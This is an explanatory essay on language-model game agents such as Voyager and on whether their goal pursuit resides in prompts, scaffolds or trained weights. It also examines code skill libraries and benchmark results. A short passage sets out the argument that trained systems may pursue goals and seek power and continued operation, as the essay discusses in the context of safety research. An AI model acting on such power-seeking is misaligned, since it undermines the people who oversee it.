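# Language-model-driven game agents and where their goal pursuit resides

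## What are these agents, and what would it mean to locate their goal pursuit?

Language-model-driven game agents are programs that use a language model to play video games. A language model is a neural network trained to predict text, and often images too, and then tuned to follow instructions. A person types in a goal, such as getting a diamond, and the language model splits it into steps, writes a plan or code for each, and in many systems judges whether the step worked. Another component, or the same network after more training, produces the movements in the game. Much of the work uses Minecraft, a game about mining and building in a world of blocks. Well-known examples include Voyager and JARVIS-1, both from 2023, and Google DeepMind's SIMA 2, from 2025.

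The better agents of this kind take up goals they weren't trained on and try something else when a step fails, so people naturally describe them as pursuing goals. But each agent is made of parts with different histories, and it is not obvious which part the description fits.

### Why researchers use open-world games

Minecraft places the player in a randomly generated landscape and, as *Spatial Reasoning and Planning for Deep Embodied Agents* (2024) points out, sets no fixed challenges or requirements for completing the game. A chess program gets a win, loss or draw at the end of every game, but an open-world player gets almost no such signal. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) compares this to the physical world, where tasks also lack a clear reward. Someone or something therefore has to supply the goal, which makes these games useful for studying where goals come from.

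Most things in Minecraft also require something else first. To make a diamond pickaxe, for example, the player starts by hitting a tree for logs, cuts the logs into planks, and makes sticks and a crafting table from the planks. At the table, the player makes a wooden pickaxe from planks and sticks, then uses it to break stone into cobblestone, which is needed for both a stone pickaxe and a furnace. Only a stone pickaxe or a better one can mine iron ore. The player smelts the ore into ingots in the furnace and combines them with sticks to make an iron pickaxe, the tool that *VistaWise* (2025) lists for mining diamonds deep underground. The player then makes the diamond pickaxe from diamonds and two more sticks.

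In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) timed skilled players on this sequence. The median player had a crafting table after 50 seconds and stone tools after 2.3 minutes, but the diamond pickaxe took more than 20 minutes, or about 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. Random trial and error makes little progress because collecting one log takes 60 attack actions in a row. A player who attacked with probability 1/2 at each step would succeed with probability (1/2)^60.

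Researchers who want a score have to add one. In the diamond task of the MineRL competitions, a log earns 1 point and a diamond earns 1,024, according to the reward table in *Forgetful Experience Replay in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations* (2020). *SEIHAI* (2021) adds that an item earns points only the first time the agent obtains it. Such a reward is already a list of subgoals written by someone who knows the game.

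### The parts and how people train them

A policy is any mapping from what an agent observes to what it does, whether the agent plans ahead or only reacts. A controller turns a short instruction or a function call into movements and key presses. The scaffold, or harness, is the program around a language model that feeds it observations, stores its memory, calls tools and repeats the loop. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines scaffolding more loosely, as additional software that helps a model perform certain tasks.

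Baker and colleagues trained a Minecraft policy using the three main methods one after another. They recorded hired players, trained a network to infer key presses from video, and used it to label some 70,000 hours of Minecraft footage from the internet. Then they trained a policy to reproduce the labelled actions, which is called imitation learning. This policy could chop trees and occasionally made a crafting table, averaging 0.19 per hour of play compared with 5.44 for the hired players. Next, they fine-tuned the policy, which means training an existing model further on narrower data, in this case videos of the opening minutes of a game. Finally, they used reinforcement learning, in which the policy played by itself, its behaviour received a numerical score called a reward, and training made high-scoring behaviour more likely. The policy then made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of ten-minute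 episodes. When the researchers started reinforcement learning from a random network instead, the policy never even learned to collect logs reliably.

### Three designs

One way to build a game agent is to train a policy from scratch, without a language model or human recordings. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) did this in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* with DreamerV3, which learns a world model (a network that predicts what happens next given an action) and practises inside its predictions. Every agent they trained on Minecraft found diamonds within 100 million steps, though with a setting that made blocks easier to break than the human interface allows. *World Models with Hints of Large Language Models for Goal Achieving* (2024) explains that the reward gave one point for each of twelve items on the way from log to diamond. The training signal therefore included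 the stages of the task. The finished policy is good at this one chain, and a user has no way to ask it for something else, such as a house.

Another design puts a language model in charge of a separate controller. Voyager's language model writes code that uses Mineflayer, a Minecraft scripting library, while JARVIS-1's passes short instructions to a policy that other researchers had trained. Such policies build on the VPT work. *MineEvolve* (2026) describes how STEVE-1 extended VPT to follow brief text or visual instructions, and notes that this line of research did little to address long plans or recovery from failure. The language model is meant to handle both.

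Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Buyya (2026), in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, write the loop of such an agent as a few linked functions. At each step t the scaffold combines the old memory, the new observation O, the previous reasoning and the feedback from the last action into a new memory M. The language model, with parameters θ, then produces a piece of reasoning Z, and the action A depends on that reasoning and on the memory:

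Z_t ~ P_θ(Z_t | M_t, O_t), then A_t ~ π_θ(A_t | Z_t, M_t)

The notation separates θ and M, which people conflate when they talk casually about "the agent". The parameters θ come from training and stay fixed while the agent plays. M changes at every step and normally includes any goal that someone has just typed in.

The remaining design has no separate controller. Engineers fine-tune a model that already handles images and text so that the same network also outputs actions, which makes it a vision-language-action model. SIMA 2, for example, is a version of Google's Gemini that writes text in a fixed format, which a parser converts into key presses and mouse movements.

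Scores are hard to compare across these designs. Voyager gets about as far through the sequence of Minecraft tools as DreamerV3. But DreamerV3 had to learn its movements, while Mineflayer gives Voyager high-level actions that, as Hafner et al. point out, people engineered specifically for the game.

### Behaviour that would count as flexible goal pursuit

Flexible goal pursuit means taking on new goals without retraining, choosing methods that suit the situation, and changing those methods when they fail. An observer can check much of this without looking inside the network.

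The VPT policy cannot accept new goals. It responds only to what has been on the screen, and Baker and colleagues say they cannot ask it for a specific task. SIMA 1, the predecessor of SIMA 2, could follow typed instructions in several games, but only for tasks of about ten seconds. Google DeepMind's *A generalist AI agent for 3D virtual environments* (2024) also reports a control test in which the agent had no language training or instructions. Its behaviour became "appropriate but aimless". For example, it might gather resources because that was a frequent behaviour.

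That example shows that subgoals, the intermediate results that an agent pursues because they help it reach something further, are easy to misidentify. An agent that gathers wood may be preparing for a later step, or it may be copying human players, who gather wood all the time. Researchers can test for a subgoal by changing whether it is useful and checking whether the agent's behaviour changes. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test in a simple grid world, with the language model GPT-OSS-20B choosing each move. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, which was now useless, the agent still picked it up in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its wasted moves went towards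 it. The researchers conjecture that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

A researcher can test whether an agent replaces a failed method by blocking its usual route. For instance, the researcher can start the agent far from any tree and watch whether it finds wood another way or repeats the same plan. The agent's behavior can be compared with human play in the *MineRL* (2019) recordings, which include players who took longer paths to an item when the usual earlier items were unavailable.

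Persistence is better evidence of goal pursuit when the agent also stops once the job is done. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) asked models to stack fifteen blocks and made the tower collapse at a height fixed in advance. The model could then give up or rebuild. In another task, it could measure a block as often as it liked before stating the height, with each extra measurement worth less than the one before. The researchers count a high number of measurements as a sign of goal-directedness, but they concede that language models sometimes fall into a loop and repeat the same output, which looks exactly like determination.

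Failure is ambiguous as well, because an agent may lack the skill and still be doing its best. Everitt and colleagues deal with this by defining goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities towards a given goal. They test each skill separately, estimate how well the model would do if it used those skills fully, and compute

goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (score with full use of its skills − random score)

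Suppose random choices give towers of 15 cm on average, full use of the model's measuring skill would give 17 cm, and the model builds towers of 16 cm. Its goal-directedness is then 0.5, regardless of what a better model could have built. Most of the models tested, all from early 2025 or before, fell short of 1. They typically measured blocks carefully when that was the whole task, but carelessly when it was a step in a larger one.

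Even a careful measure of this sort does not settle what the goal is. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, partly because goals can be specified at any level of detail. The same moves may serve the goal of winning a tennis match or of winning it by a certain margin. Similarly, an agent that walks towards iron ore might be after the ore, the pickaxe or the diamond. This objection is stronger against the claim that a system has a goal of its own than against experiments in which researchers give several systems the same stated goal and compare what they do. Most of the evidence on game agents comes from such experiments.

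### Three senses of "reside"

Suppose an agent passes these tests. Asking where its goal pursuit resides can still mean different things.

Locating an agent's goal pursuit can mean finding the part its performance depends on. Researchers test this with an ablation, an experiment that removes or replaces one component and measures the change. *LiveCraft* (Xie, Hong and colleagues, 2026) comes close to an ablation with current models. It tested Claude Opus 5.5 on eight stages of Minecraft survival, scored from 0 to 100. The model averaged 30.3, the best of four systems, when it played through screenshots, a keyboard and a mouse in a world that kept running while it reasoned. It averaged 81.0 when the game paused between its calls, supplied the game state as data, and let it use ready-made functions for moving, mining and crafting. These are single runs of each task, but the gap is large. Performance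 therefore depends heavily on the interface and on whether the game pauses, but nobody would say that the interface pursues a goal, so a part can be essential to performance without having anything to do with goals.

Locating an agent's goal pursuit can also mean finding where the content of the goal is. "Diamond" may be a word in the prompt, an entry in a memory file, a line in a reward function, or a pattern of activity inside the network. Arghal and colleagues looked for such patterns with probes, which are small classifiers trained to read facts from a network's internal activity. Their probe picked out the goal square in 83 to 99% of cases, depending on the size of the grid, though it tended to mark neighbouring squares too. The decoded maps also explained some mistakes, since on average 58% of the agent's wrong moves would have been right if the map had been accurate. But the agent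 does not necessarily use the information that a probe can read. When the researchers altered the activity in a single layer, at positions like those where the probe had worked, the agent's choices did not change. The choices changed only when the researchers altered all layers at once, and only at certain positions in the text.

Finally, it can mean identifying which process produced the ability, such as pretraining on human writing, imitation of recorded play, reinforcement learning, or a programmer writing down the plan. Two agents that behave identically could have acquired the ability in completely different ways.

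Dreamer 4, a successor to DreamerV3, shows how the answers can differ. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained it on 2,541 hours of recorded human play, without access to the real game, and then trained the policy further inside its world model. In hour-long tests, it made a stone pickaxe in over 90% of episodes, an iron pickaxe in 29%, and got a diamond in 0.7%. Gemma 3, a vision-language model they fine-tuned on the same recordings, made an iron pickaxe in 11%.

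Performance here depends heavily on the trained network, since a different network with different training did much worse. But the order of the subgoals is set outside the network. The policy receives only a marker showing which of twenty tasks is current, and during the tests a fixed sequence of prompts led it from one task to the next until it reached diamonds. The skill of mining and crafting came from human recordings and simulated practice, and the plan came from the researchers. Replacing the fixed sequence with a language model that chose the next task would produce an agent of the second design with the same policy, and this agent would look much more like something that pursues goals.

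### Why the location matters

According to one prominent argument about the dangers of AI, machine learning by default produces systems that pursue goals, and such systems will tend to seek power because resources and continued operation help with almost any goal (the thesis of instrumental convergence). Everitt and colleagues similarly call excessive goal-directedness a prerequisite for AI systems that use unsafe means towards a long-term goal. The argument's claim about training depends on where goal pursuit resides. If training alone puts flexible goal pursuit into a network, any sufficiently trained network could pose this danger, whatever program it runs in. If a scaffold has to supply the goals, the memory and the repeated attempts, a developer adds goal pursuit on purpose and can read, limit or remove what they added. That would be only partly reassuring, because anyone else with access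 to the same model could also write a scaffold. If the ability comes mainly from pretraining on human writing, a network may be able to pursue almost any goal that a prompt describes without having a settled goal of its own, in which case much depends on who writes the prompt.

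## How does Voyager choose tasks and write the code that carries them out?

In May 2023, a team from NVIDIA and four American universities released Voyager, an early attempt to have a language model play Minecraft by writing programs. Later agents have gone much further. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026) describes four agents that wrote programs for the same scripting library as Voyager and killed the Ender Dragon, the game's final boss. Voyager is still a good place to begin because the team published all of Voyager's prompts, so anyone can check which goals people wrote down and which ones the model came up with.

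*VOYAGER* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) uses GPT-4 to propose tasks, write code, and judge whether the code worked, with a different prompt for each job. Lecture slides on Voyager from UT Austin (2023) call the code writer the "actor" and the judge the "critic". The three jobs are separate calls to the same network, and the scaffold carries the results from one call to the next.

### Choosing a task

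Voyager starts each cycle by prompting GPT-4 for one new task. The ultimate goal given in the prompt is to "discover as many diverse things as possible", complete a wide range of tasks and become the world's best Minecraft player. The task must be a short phrase with a verb, a quantity and an item, and it should be new and interesting but within the player's current abilities. GPT-4 may not suggest building a shelter, even at night, because the player would then stay in one place. It also may not suggest placing, building, planting or trading, because the critic cannot see the screen to confirm the result. The prompt also includes a sample answer that gives a first task, which is to get a wood log if the inventory is empty.

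The version of GPT-4 available to the researchers accepted only text, so the scaffold describes the world in words. It lists what the player is carrying and wearing, the blocks and creatures within 32 blocks, the contents of known chests, the type of landscape, the time of day, and the player's health, hunger and position. It also lists the tasks Voyager has completed or failed.

At first, GPT-4 gets only part of this description. Until Voyager has completed five tasks, the description includes only the player's equipment, position, nearby blocks and a short list of basic items, such as logs, planks, sticks and pickaxes. Creatures are added after five tasks, the full inventory after seven, and health, hunger and the time of day after fifteen. From then on, the older model GPT-3.5 also writes questions about the situation, such as how to find food in a jungle, and answers them with the help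 of a Minecraft wiki. The researchers wanted Voyager to start with basic skills. The schedule probably helps, because a model given information about little besides wood and simple tools will tend to propose making more simple tools.

The researchers also set up the game so that a player who dies reappears nearby with everything they were carrying. Dying therefore has almost no consequences, and GPT-4 is not allowed to propose building shelters, so Voyager's behaviour is poor evidence about whether an agent of this kind would try to protect itself.

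### Writing and running a program

The scaffold then puts the task into the prompt for writing code, which does not mention discovering diverse things. In this prompt, the researchers ask GPT-4 to explain why the last attempt failed, if there was one, write a step-by-step plan, and then write a JavaScript function that completes whatever task the user specifies.

GPT-4's prompt includes eight functions that the researchers wrote, a list of Mineflayer commands, and up to five relevant programs from the skill library, where Voyager keeps programs that worked. One of the researchers' functions, `mineBlock`, takes the name of a block and a number, finds matching blocks nearby, and passes them to a Mineflayer add-on, which walks to each one and digs it out. `craftItem` walks to a crafting table, looks up the recipe and follows it. `killMob` finds the nearest creature of a given kind and attacks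 it. One line of code therefore replaces the long run of attack actions that a policy using the normal controls needs to collect a single log.

Mineflayer is hand-written software that simulates the player's movement, tracks creatures, and can find any type of block in milliseconds. For walking, Voyager uses *mineflayer pathfinder*, a plugin based on A*, a standard algorithm for finding an efficient route between two points. The plugin can dig through blocks or place new ones to get past an obstacle, and it updates the route when the surroundings change. Some of Voyager's seemingly flexible behaviour is therefore route-finding by this plugin, and the system has no trained controller.

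Mineflayer also reads information that a human player would have to look for. Faldor and colleagues point out that it reveals blocks behind solid rock. Wang and colleagues tell GPT-4 never to search beyond 32 blocks and not to "cheat," which limits how much Voyager can exploit this information.

### Correcting a failed program

One failed program in the paper shows how the loop works. GPT-4 had written a function called `craftAcaciaAxe`, which obtained acacia planks and sticks and then called `craftItem` to make an "acacia_axe". The name was a reasonable guess because Minecraft has acacia logs and planks, but an axe made from any wood is a wooden axe. `craftItem` found no item called "acacia_axe" and stopped with an error message that gave the name and the line of code responsible. The scaffold copied the message and the failed program into the next prompt. GPT-4 then wrote `craftWoodenAxe`,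 which used the same three planks and two sticks to make a "wooden_axe".

The paper shows this program without the task it was written for, so the imaginary axe could have come from either the prompt that chooses tasks or the one that writes code. If it came from the code-writing prompt, GPT-4 corrected the method and kept the goal. If the task itself was to craft an acacia axe, GPT-4 replaced that goal with crafting the closest item that existed.

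Some programs fail without an error in the code. In another example, a program for making a stone shovel ran out of materials, and the game chat showed that the player needed two more sticks for the shovel and two more planks for the sticks. GPT-4 then added steps to mine a log, cut planks and make sticks. The researchers had added messages of this sort to the Mineflayer functions, so their code did part of what looks like GPT-4 working backwards from a goal. The code identified what was missing, and GPT-4 worked out how to get it.

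A program can also run to the end and still fail the task, so after each attempt the scaffold sends the task and the player's new state to GPT-4, which acts as a critic. The critic returns its reasoning, a verdict of true or false, and advice if the verdict is false. In one example from its prompt, the task is to craft a wooden pickaxe, but the player has only a crafting table, six planks and four sticks. The verdict is false, and the advice is to craft the pickaxe from three planks and two sticks.

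If the verdict is that the task succeeded, the scaffold saves the program and requests a new task. Otherwise GPT-4 tries again, with a limit of four attempts in total. After the fourth failure, the scaffold adds the task to the failed list and moves on, though GPT-4 may propose it again later. The researchers set this limit as a constant in their code, so we can learn little about GPT-4 from Voyager's persistence at a single task.

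The researchers use GPT-4 through OpenAI's programming interface and do no training, so the model's weights stay the same. Everything Voyager learns goes into what Arunkumar and colleagues call the memory M, which here holds its task lists and stored programs. In The Decoder's *Minecraft bot Voyager programs itself using GPT-4*, Jim Fan, an NVIDIA researcher who advised the project, compares running code to training a model, and the collection of skills to the trained model.

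### What Voyager achieved

Wang and colleagues ran Voyager three times, for 160 prompting iterations each. An iteration is roughly one round of writing a program and running it. Voyager obtained 63, 58 and 67 different items in the three runs, an average of 63. Not every item represents a completed goal, since the lists include dirt, gravel and several kinds of common stone that a player picks up while digging for something else.

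At the time, no language-model agent could play Minecraft without modification, so the researchers adapted three methods designed for text tasks. ReAct has a model alternate between reasoning and acting. Reflexion adds written reflection on mistakes. AutoGPT splits a large goal into subgoals and works through them. The researchers told all three to explore the world and get as many items as possible. ReAct and Reflexion never collected more than five items in a run, while AutoGPT collected 11, 22 and 25.

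The table shows the average number of iterations each agent needed to reach each level of tools, with the number of successful runs in brackets.

| Agent | Wooden tool | Stone tool | Iron tool | Diamond tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | none (0 of 3) | none (0 of 3) | none (0 of 3) | none (0 of 3) |
| Reflexion | none (0 of 3) | none (0 of 3) | none (0 of 3) | none (0 of 3) |
| AutoGPT | 92 (3 of 3) | 94 (3 of 3) | 135 (3 of 3) | none (0 of 3) |
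| Voyager | 6 (3 of 3) | 11 (3 of 3) | 21 (3 of 3) | 102 (1 of 3) |

Voyager reached the diamond level in one of only three runs, which is weak evidence of how often it would get that far. The three successes out of three in the AutoGPT row are hard to reconcile with the paper's lists of collected items, which include an AutoGPT run without a single tool.

AutoGPT is still the most useful comparison because it also relied on GPT-4 to break down the goal. The gap between AutoGPT and Voyager must therefore come mostly from the programs around the model, and the paper's ablations also indicate that several of Voyager's programs contribute to its performance. But Voyager's developers adapted the competing methods themselves, and methods designed for Minecraft might have done better. ReAct and Reflexion were at a particular disadvantage because they had no component for turning a vague instruction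 into concrete tasks.

Voyager relies on Mineflayer to perceive and move in the game, so Wang and colleagues did not compare it with agents that play from the screen. They say they were not trying to solve perception or motor control. Their results therefore show what GPT-4 can do when other software handles both.

### Who set which goals

People set the overall goal, banned certain kinds of task, and fixed the form a task could take, but GPT-4 chose the individual tasks. Voyager spends at most four iterations on a task, so a run of 160 iterations includes at least 40 attempted tasks, and nobody listed them in advance.

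The three runs also went in different directions. One crossed a desert and ended with cactus and green dye, which players make by smelting cactus. Another began in a snowy area and produced a snowball, amethyst and a spyglass. The run that found diamonds made a clock and a diamond sword but no diamond pickaxe, which would have been more useful for further mining. That makes sense if the goal is variety. It also means that many of Voyager's tasks are not subgoals in the strict sense, because they don't help with later tasks the way making planks does. Green dye only adds a new item, which is what the researchers asked for.

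Voyager's mistakes are good evidence that the tasks came from GPT-4. The model sometimes proposed crafting a copper sword or a copper chestplate, neither of which existed in the game at the time. The prompt did not mention these items, and Voyager could not have seen them in the world. GPT-4 presumably extended a pattern, since Minecraft did have swords and chestplates made of other metals. No code could complete such a task, but the four-attempt limit let Voyager drop it even if GPT-4 never worked out that it was impossible.

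The same model made similar errors when writing code. For example, it tried to use cobblestone as furnace fuel and called functions that did not exist. Its knowledge of Minecraft was broad enough for it to suggest dozens of sensible tasks but unreliable in the details, and Voyager depended on the game and the code interpreter to catch the errors.

Voyager's pursuit of its goal is split across several calls to GPT-4. The call that proposes a task includes the overall goal but does not produce any actions. The call that writes the code includes the task but not the reason for it, and the critic checks one task at a time. Only the scaffold connects these calls, through a short loop that has no information about Minecraft beyond what passes through it. Voyager's goal of discovering new things is most accurately described as a sentence in the task-proposing prompt, which the scaffold sends to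 GPT-4 again in every cycle.

A person can also propose Voyager's tasks or criticise its results. Because Voyager had no visual input, Wang and colleagues had people help it build a house and a Nether portal, the gateway to another region of the game. In one arrangement, a person broke the project into steps, replacing the task proposer. In the other, a person looked at the structure and criticised it, replacing the critic. GPT-4 still wrote the code in both. The part of Voyager that writes programs can therefore work with goals from a person or from another call to the model.

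### What later agents did without a task proposer

Models have improved greatly since GPT-4. In *Orak* (2025), a benchmark that covers many video games, o3-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each crafted six target items in Minecraft, including a diamond pickaxe, within 100 steps. Six open-source models crafted none, though some of these models were very small. The scaffold was similar in these tests, so the difference came from the models, whereas the comparison between Voyager and AutoGPT showed that the same model can do much better with a different scaffold.

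Agents still write Mineflayer programs. *MineCEraft* (2026) is a benchmark for construction tasks, a type of task that Voyager banned. Its agent writes a plan in words, then translates it into JavaScript with the help of a ready-made skill library.

The four agents that Faldor and colleagues tested had much less help in choosing tasks. Each was a general-purpose coding agent running Gemini 4 Argon. The researchers gave them the standard Mineflayer library with its pathfinding plugin and one paragraph about the game, which told them to defeat the Ender Dragon and decide among themselves how to share the work. The agents had no prompt for proposing tasks and no supplied skill library. But their general instructions, which were the same for every environment, told them to check the results of their actions, build reusable tools and keep notes in a shared memory.

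The agents worked out the rest of the plan, which had thirteen main steps. Ten minutes into the run, one agent proposed a division of labour in the game's chat, another answered with a different plan, and they soon settled into roles. To find the portal to the dragon, an agent threw two Eyes of Ender, which fly towards the nearest stronghold. It recorded their flight from two places and calculated that the flight paths crossed at a point 43 metres from the portal room. Later, the dragon kept returning to full health. One agent realised that healing crystals were the cause and that the players could reach them by stacking dirt. The team needed 2,783 programs and just over 27 hours to win.

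This was a single run on Easy difficulty. The players died 605 times, and 22% of their programs ended in an error. Some of the deaths were deliberate. When the dragon got stuck, all four players jumped into the void so that they would wake up in their beds and the dragon would reset. Unlike Voyager, they could lose what they were carrying when they died, and they spent a lot of effort recovering one another's belongings. Nobody had told them to reset the dragon this way or to recover the belongings.

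The run shows that a separate task proposer, which Voyager used to turn a broad directive into manageable steps, is no longer necessary for a long chain of subgoals in a familiar game. Mineflayer still did all the walking, digging and fighting. Faldor and colleagues caution that Gemini 4 Argon had already learned a great deal about Minecraft and Mineflayer from its training data. The run therefore does not show that the agents could make a comparable plan in a game they had never encountered.

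## What do libraries of code skills store, and can people inspect them?

Voyager's skill library holds most of what the agent learns in one task and uses in another. Its programs are ordinary JavaScript, so people can read them more easily than any other part of the agent's knowledge.

Language models wrote programs for robots before Voyager. In Code as Policies, a 2022 project, a language model turned typed instructions into programs that a robot could run. Wang and colleagues list it among earlier systems that had no skill library.

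### How Voyager stores and finds a program

Once the critic marks a task as successful, the scaffold sends the program to GPT-3.5, which describes it in at most six sentences. The scaffold then passes the description to an embedding model, a network that turns text into a vector (a long list of numbers) so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. A database stores the program under the vector of its description.

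For each new task, GPT-3.5 writes a general suggestion for solving it. The scaffold adds the latest feedback from the game, turns the combined text into a vector, and fetches the five programs whose descriptions have the closest vectors. It searches again before every attempt, so if the first attempt fails because the player has no sticks, the second search may find a program for making sticks.

The scaffold puts the full code of these programs into GPT-4's prompt, with an instruction to reuse them as much as possible. The prompt also asks GPT-4 to write functions that later functions can call, and to check for the items a function needs instead of assuming that the player has them. An invented skill that follows these rules might look like this:

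```javascript
async function makeTorches(bot) {
  const count = (name) => bot.inventory.count(mcData.itemsByName[name].id);
  if (count("coal") < 1) await mineCoal(bot);
  if (count("stick") < 1) await craftSticks(bot);
  await craftItem(bot, "torch", 1);
}
```

Here `mineCoal` and `craftSticks` are simpler skills from the library, while `craftItem` is one of the functions that the researchers supplied. `mineCoal` might call a skill that makes a wooden pickaxe, and `craftSticks` might call one that makes planks, so a few lines of code can produce a long sequence of actions in the game. A later skill for exploring caves could call `makeTorches` in a single line.

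### A test in a new world

Wang and colleagues tested whether the library helps with unfamiliar tasks by emptying the player's inventory, moving the player to a new world, and setting four tasks that Voyager had not attempted before. Each agent had three attempts at each task, with up to 50 prompting iterations per attempt. GPT-4 split the tasks into subgoals for both Voyager and AutoGPT. The researchers also gave Voyager's library to AutoGPT.

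The table shows the average number of iterations, with the number of successful attempts in brackets.

| Agent | Diamond pickaxe | Golden sword | Lava bucket | Compass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGPT | none (0 of 3) | none (0 of 3) | none (0 of 3) | none (0 of 3) |
| AutoGPT with Voyager's library | 39 (1 of 3) | 30 (1 of 3) | none (0 of 3) | 30 (2 of 3) |
| Voyager without the library | 36 (2 of 3) | 30 (3 of 3) | 27 (3 of 3) | 26 (3 of 3) |
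| Voyager with the library | 19 (3 of 3) | 18 (3 of 3) | 21 (3 of 3) | 18 (3 of 3) |

Voyager succeeded in all twelve attempts with the library and in eleven of twelve without it. The library mostly saved time, reducing the iterations Voyager needed per task from about 30 to about 19. The table does not include the iterations needed to build the library. If that took one run of 160 iterations, Voyager would have to complete about fifteen tasks of this kind to save as many iterations as it used to build the library.

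The choice of tasks probably made the test easier too. All four require iron, so the same stored programs for making wooden and stone tools are useful early in each one.

The library also raised AutoGPT from no successes to four, so one agent can use programs that another agent saved. But AutoGPT with the library still did much worse than Voyager without it, even though both agents used GPT-4 and had their tasks split into subgoals. One obvious difference is that AutoGPT had no separate check, like Voyager's critic, on whether a task had succeeded.

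### What the library leaves to the model

A skill stores a procedure. `makeTorches` also contains two small subgoals, because it gets coal or sticks if the player has none. GPT-4 would have worked out those steps once, and the program could then repeat them without further reasoning. But the program contains no reason to make torches and no rule for when to make them. Voyager determines both in the call that proposes a task and the call that decides which of the five programs to use.

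A robotics experiment in *SEAR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates the contribution of a library from that of the model using it. Language models wrote control programs for robots and saved useful skills from one task to the next. On 105 simulated tasks, GPT-5.6-sol succeeded 46.9% of the time with no library, 42.4% with a library it had written itself, and 60.6% with a library written by Claude Opus 5. GPT-5.6-sol's own library consisted mostly of recipes for locating objects and had few checks on whether the robot had grasped anything. The model was the same in all three cases, so a good library contains know-how that the model does not reliably produce for itself.

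The benefit also depends on the model. Across five models and five sets of tasks, a library raised the success rate by an average of 12 percentage points where the model already succeeded 30 to 80% of the time. Where the model succeeded less often, the gain was only 3 points, partly because weak models rarely reused what they had saved. Where it already succeeded more than 80% of the time, there was little room for improvement.

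### Do agents reuse what they store?

Voyager's transfer test measured success and speed, but not how often new programs called old ones. An agent with a library might do better for another reason, such as getting more attempts. In *Library Learning Doesn't*, Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024) therefore counted reuse directly in two systems that solve mathematics problems.

LEGO-Prover saves lemmas, or small proved statements, to use in later proofs. It had collected more than 20,000, but only 1,233 appeared in the prompts that led to a finished proof, and only one of those appeared word for word in two solutions. In a test on only twelve problems, LEGO-Prover solved just one fewer when the researchers stopped it from sharing anything between problems. TroVE saves Python functions, and it successfully reused a function three times in 3,201 questions.

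*LEGO-Prover* (2023) had already acknowledged that direct reuse solved few problems, but argued that stored lemmas still helped as examples to imitate. In a follow-up, *LLM Library Learning Fails* (2025), Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si tested for this looser kind of reuse by measuring how much of each lemma reappeared in later proofs. Lemmas did influence individual proofs, but they found no sign that the same lemma helped with several problems. LEGO-Prover also used about 6 to 14 times as much computing per attempt as a simpler method without a library, and its advantage disappeared when both methods were given the same total amount of computing.

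These are good reasons not to assume that an agent becomes more capable as its library grows. But the evidence comes from mathematics, where one problem may have little in common with the next, and the researchers suspect that one of their two problem sets offers few opportunities for reuse. Skills may be easier to reuse in Minecraft, where almost everything begins with collecting wood.

The evidence for skill reuse is stronger in robotics. Wang, Li and colleagues report that 66 later programs used a skill that Opus 5 wrote for gripping a bowl by its rim. They compared runs with and without a library, with the same time per task, and estimate that the library added 8 to 10 points. But the finished programs used only 16 to 21% of the available skill files, and a few skills accounted for much of the reuse.

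### Skills that models write for themselves

Software agents outside games now use a similar idea. *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (Anthropic, 2025) introduced skills as folders of instructions, scripts and other files that an agent can load when it needs them. Anthropic published the format as an open standard that December. Two days later, Willison (2025) noted that OpenAI had added skills to the documentation of its coding agent, Codex. Many of these skills contain only a page of written instructions and no program.

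In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether such skills help by giving agents 87 tasks from areas such as science, finance and software, each with an automatic check on the result. Skills written by people with relevant experience raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5% across 18 combinations of model and scaffold. Short skills, which are also easier for people to read, helped much more than exhaustive ones.

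The researchers also asked three agents to write their own skills. In one session, they told the agent to look at a task and write a skill for it without solving the task. In a fresh session, the agent then tried to solve the task with that skill.

| Agent | No skills | Skills written by the agent | Skills written by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
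| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

All three agents did worse with their own skills than with none. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, reports a much smaller average loss of 1.3 points on an earlier version of the benchmark.

Bad advice explains only part of the loss. When Li and colleagues examined individual runs, they found that Codex and Gemini CLI often never opened the skills. With Claude Code, both sessions shared the same workspace and time, so writing the skill sometimes left no time for the task. But some of the advice was harmful. One skill confidently stated that a 3D scan used millimetres, and the agent followed it and calculated a mass that was wrong by a factor of a thousand. (The researchers later changed the check for this task to accept millimetres as well.)

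This seems to contradict the results from Voyager and the robots, where libraries written by models helped. The results probably differ because those agents saved programs after running them and seeing what happened, whereas the agents in SkillsBench had to write advice before solving the task. A model's untested ideas about how to do something may be no better than what it would have done anyway, and it may rely on them too much in a later session.

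### What people can learn by reading a skill

A code skill has named steps in a definite order, and a person can edit it, delete it or run it alone to see what it does. A network's weights, by contrast, are a huge collection of numbers that mean nothing individually. Arghal and colleagues needed trained probes just to read a goal square's location from inside a network.

The robot experiments show how useful it is that people can inspect code. Opus 5 wrote programs and also trained a neural network on recordings of those programs succeeding. When the researchers moved the camera, the programs' success rate fell to 9%, while the network's was still 69%. The cause of the programs' failure was easy to find in their code, which calculated each object's position from an assumed camera position and never checked that assumption. Nobody can point to a part of the network that explains why it kept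 working.

People can also find mistakes in Voyager's library by reading it. One skill that Wang and colleagues publish, `craftWoodenPlanks`, first checks the player's inventory for a log. If there isn't one, it calls another skill to get one but doesn't check the inventory again. It then tries to craft planks from a log type it has not identified, which cannot work. The critic presumably approved the program because the player already had a log when it ran. A programmer could find and fix this error in a few minutes.

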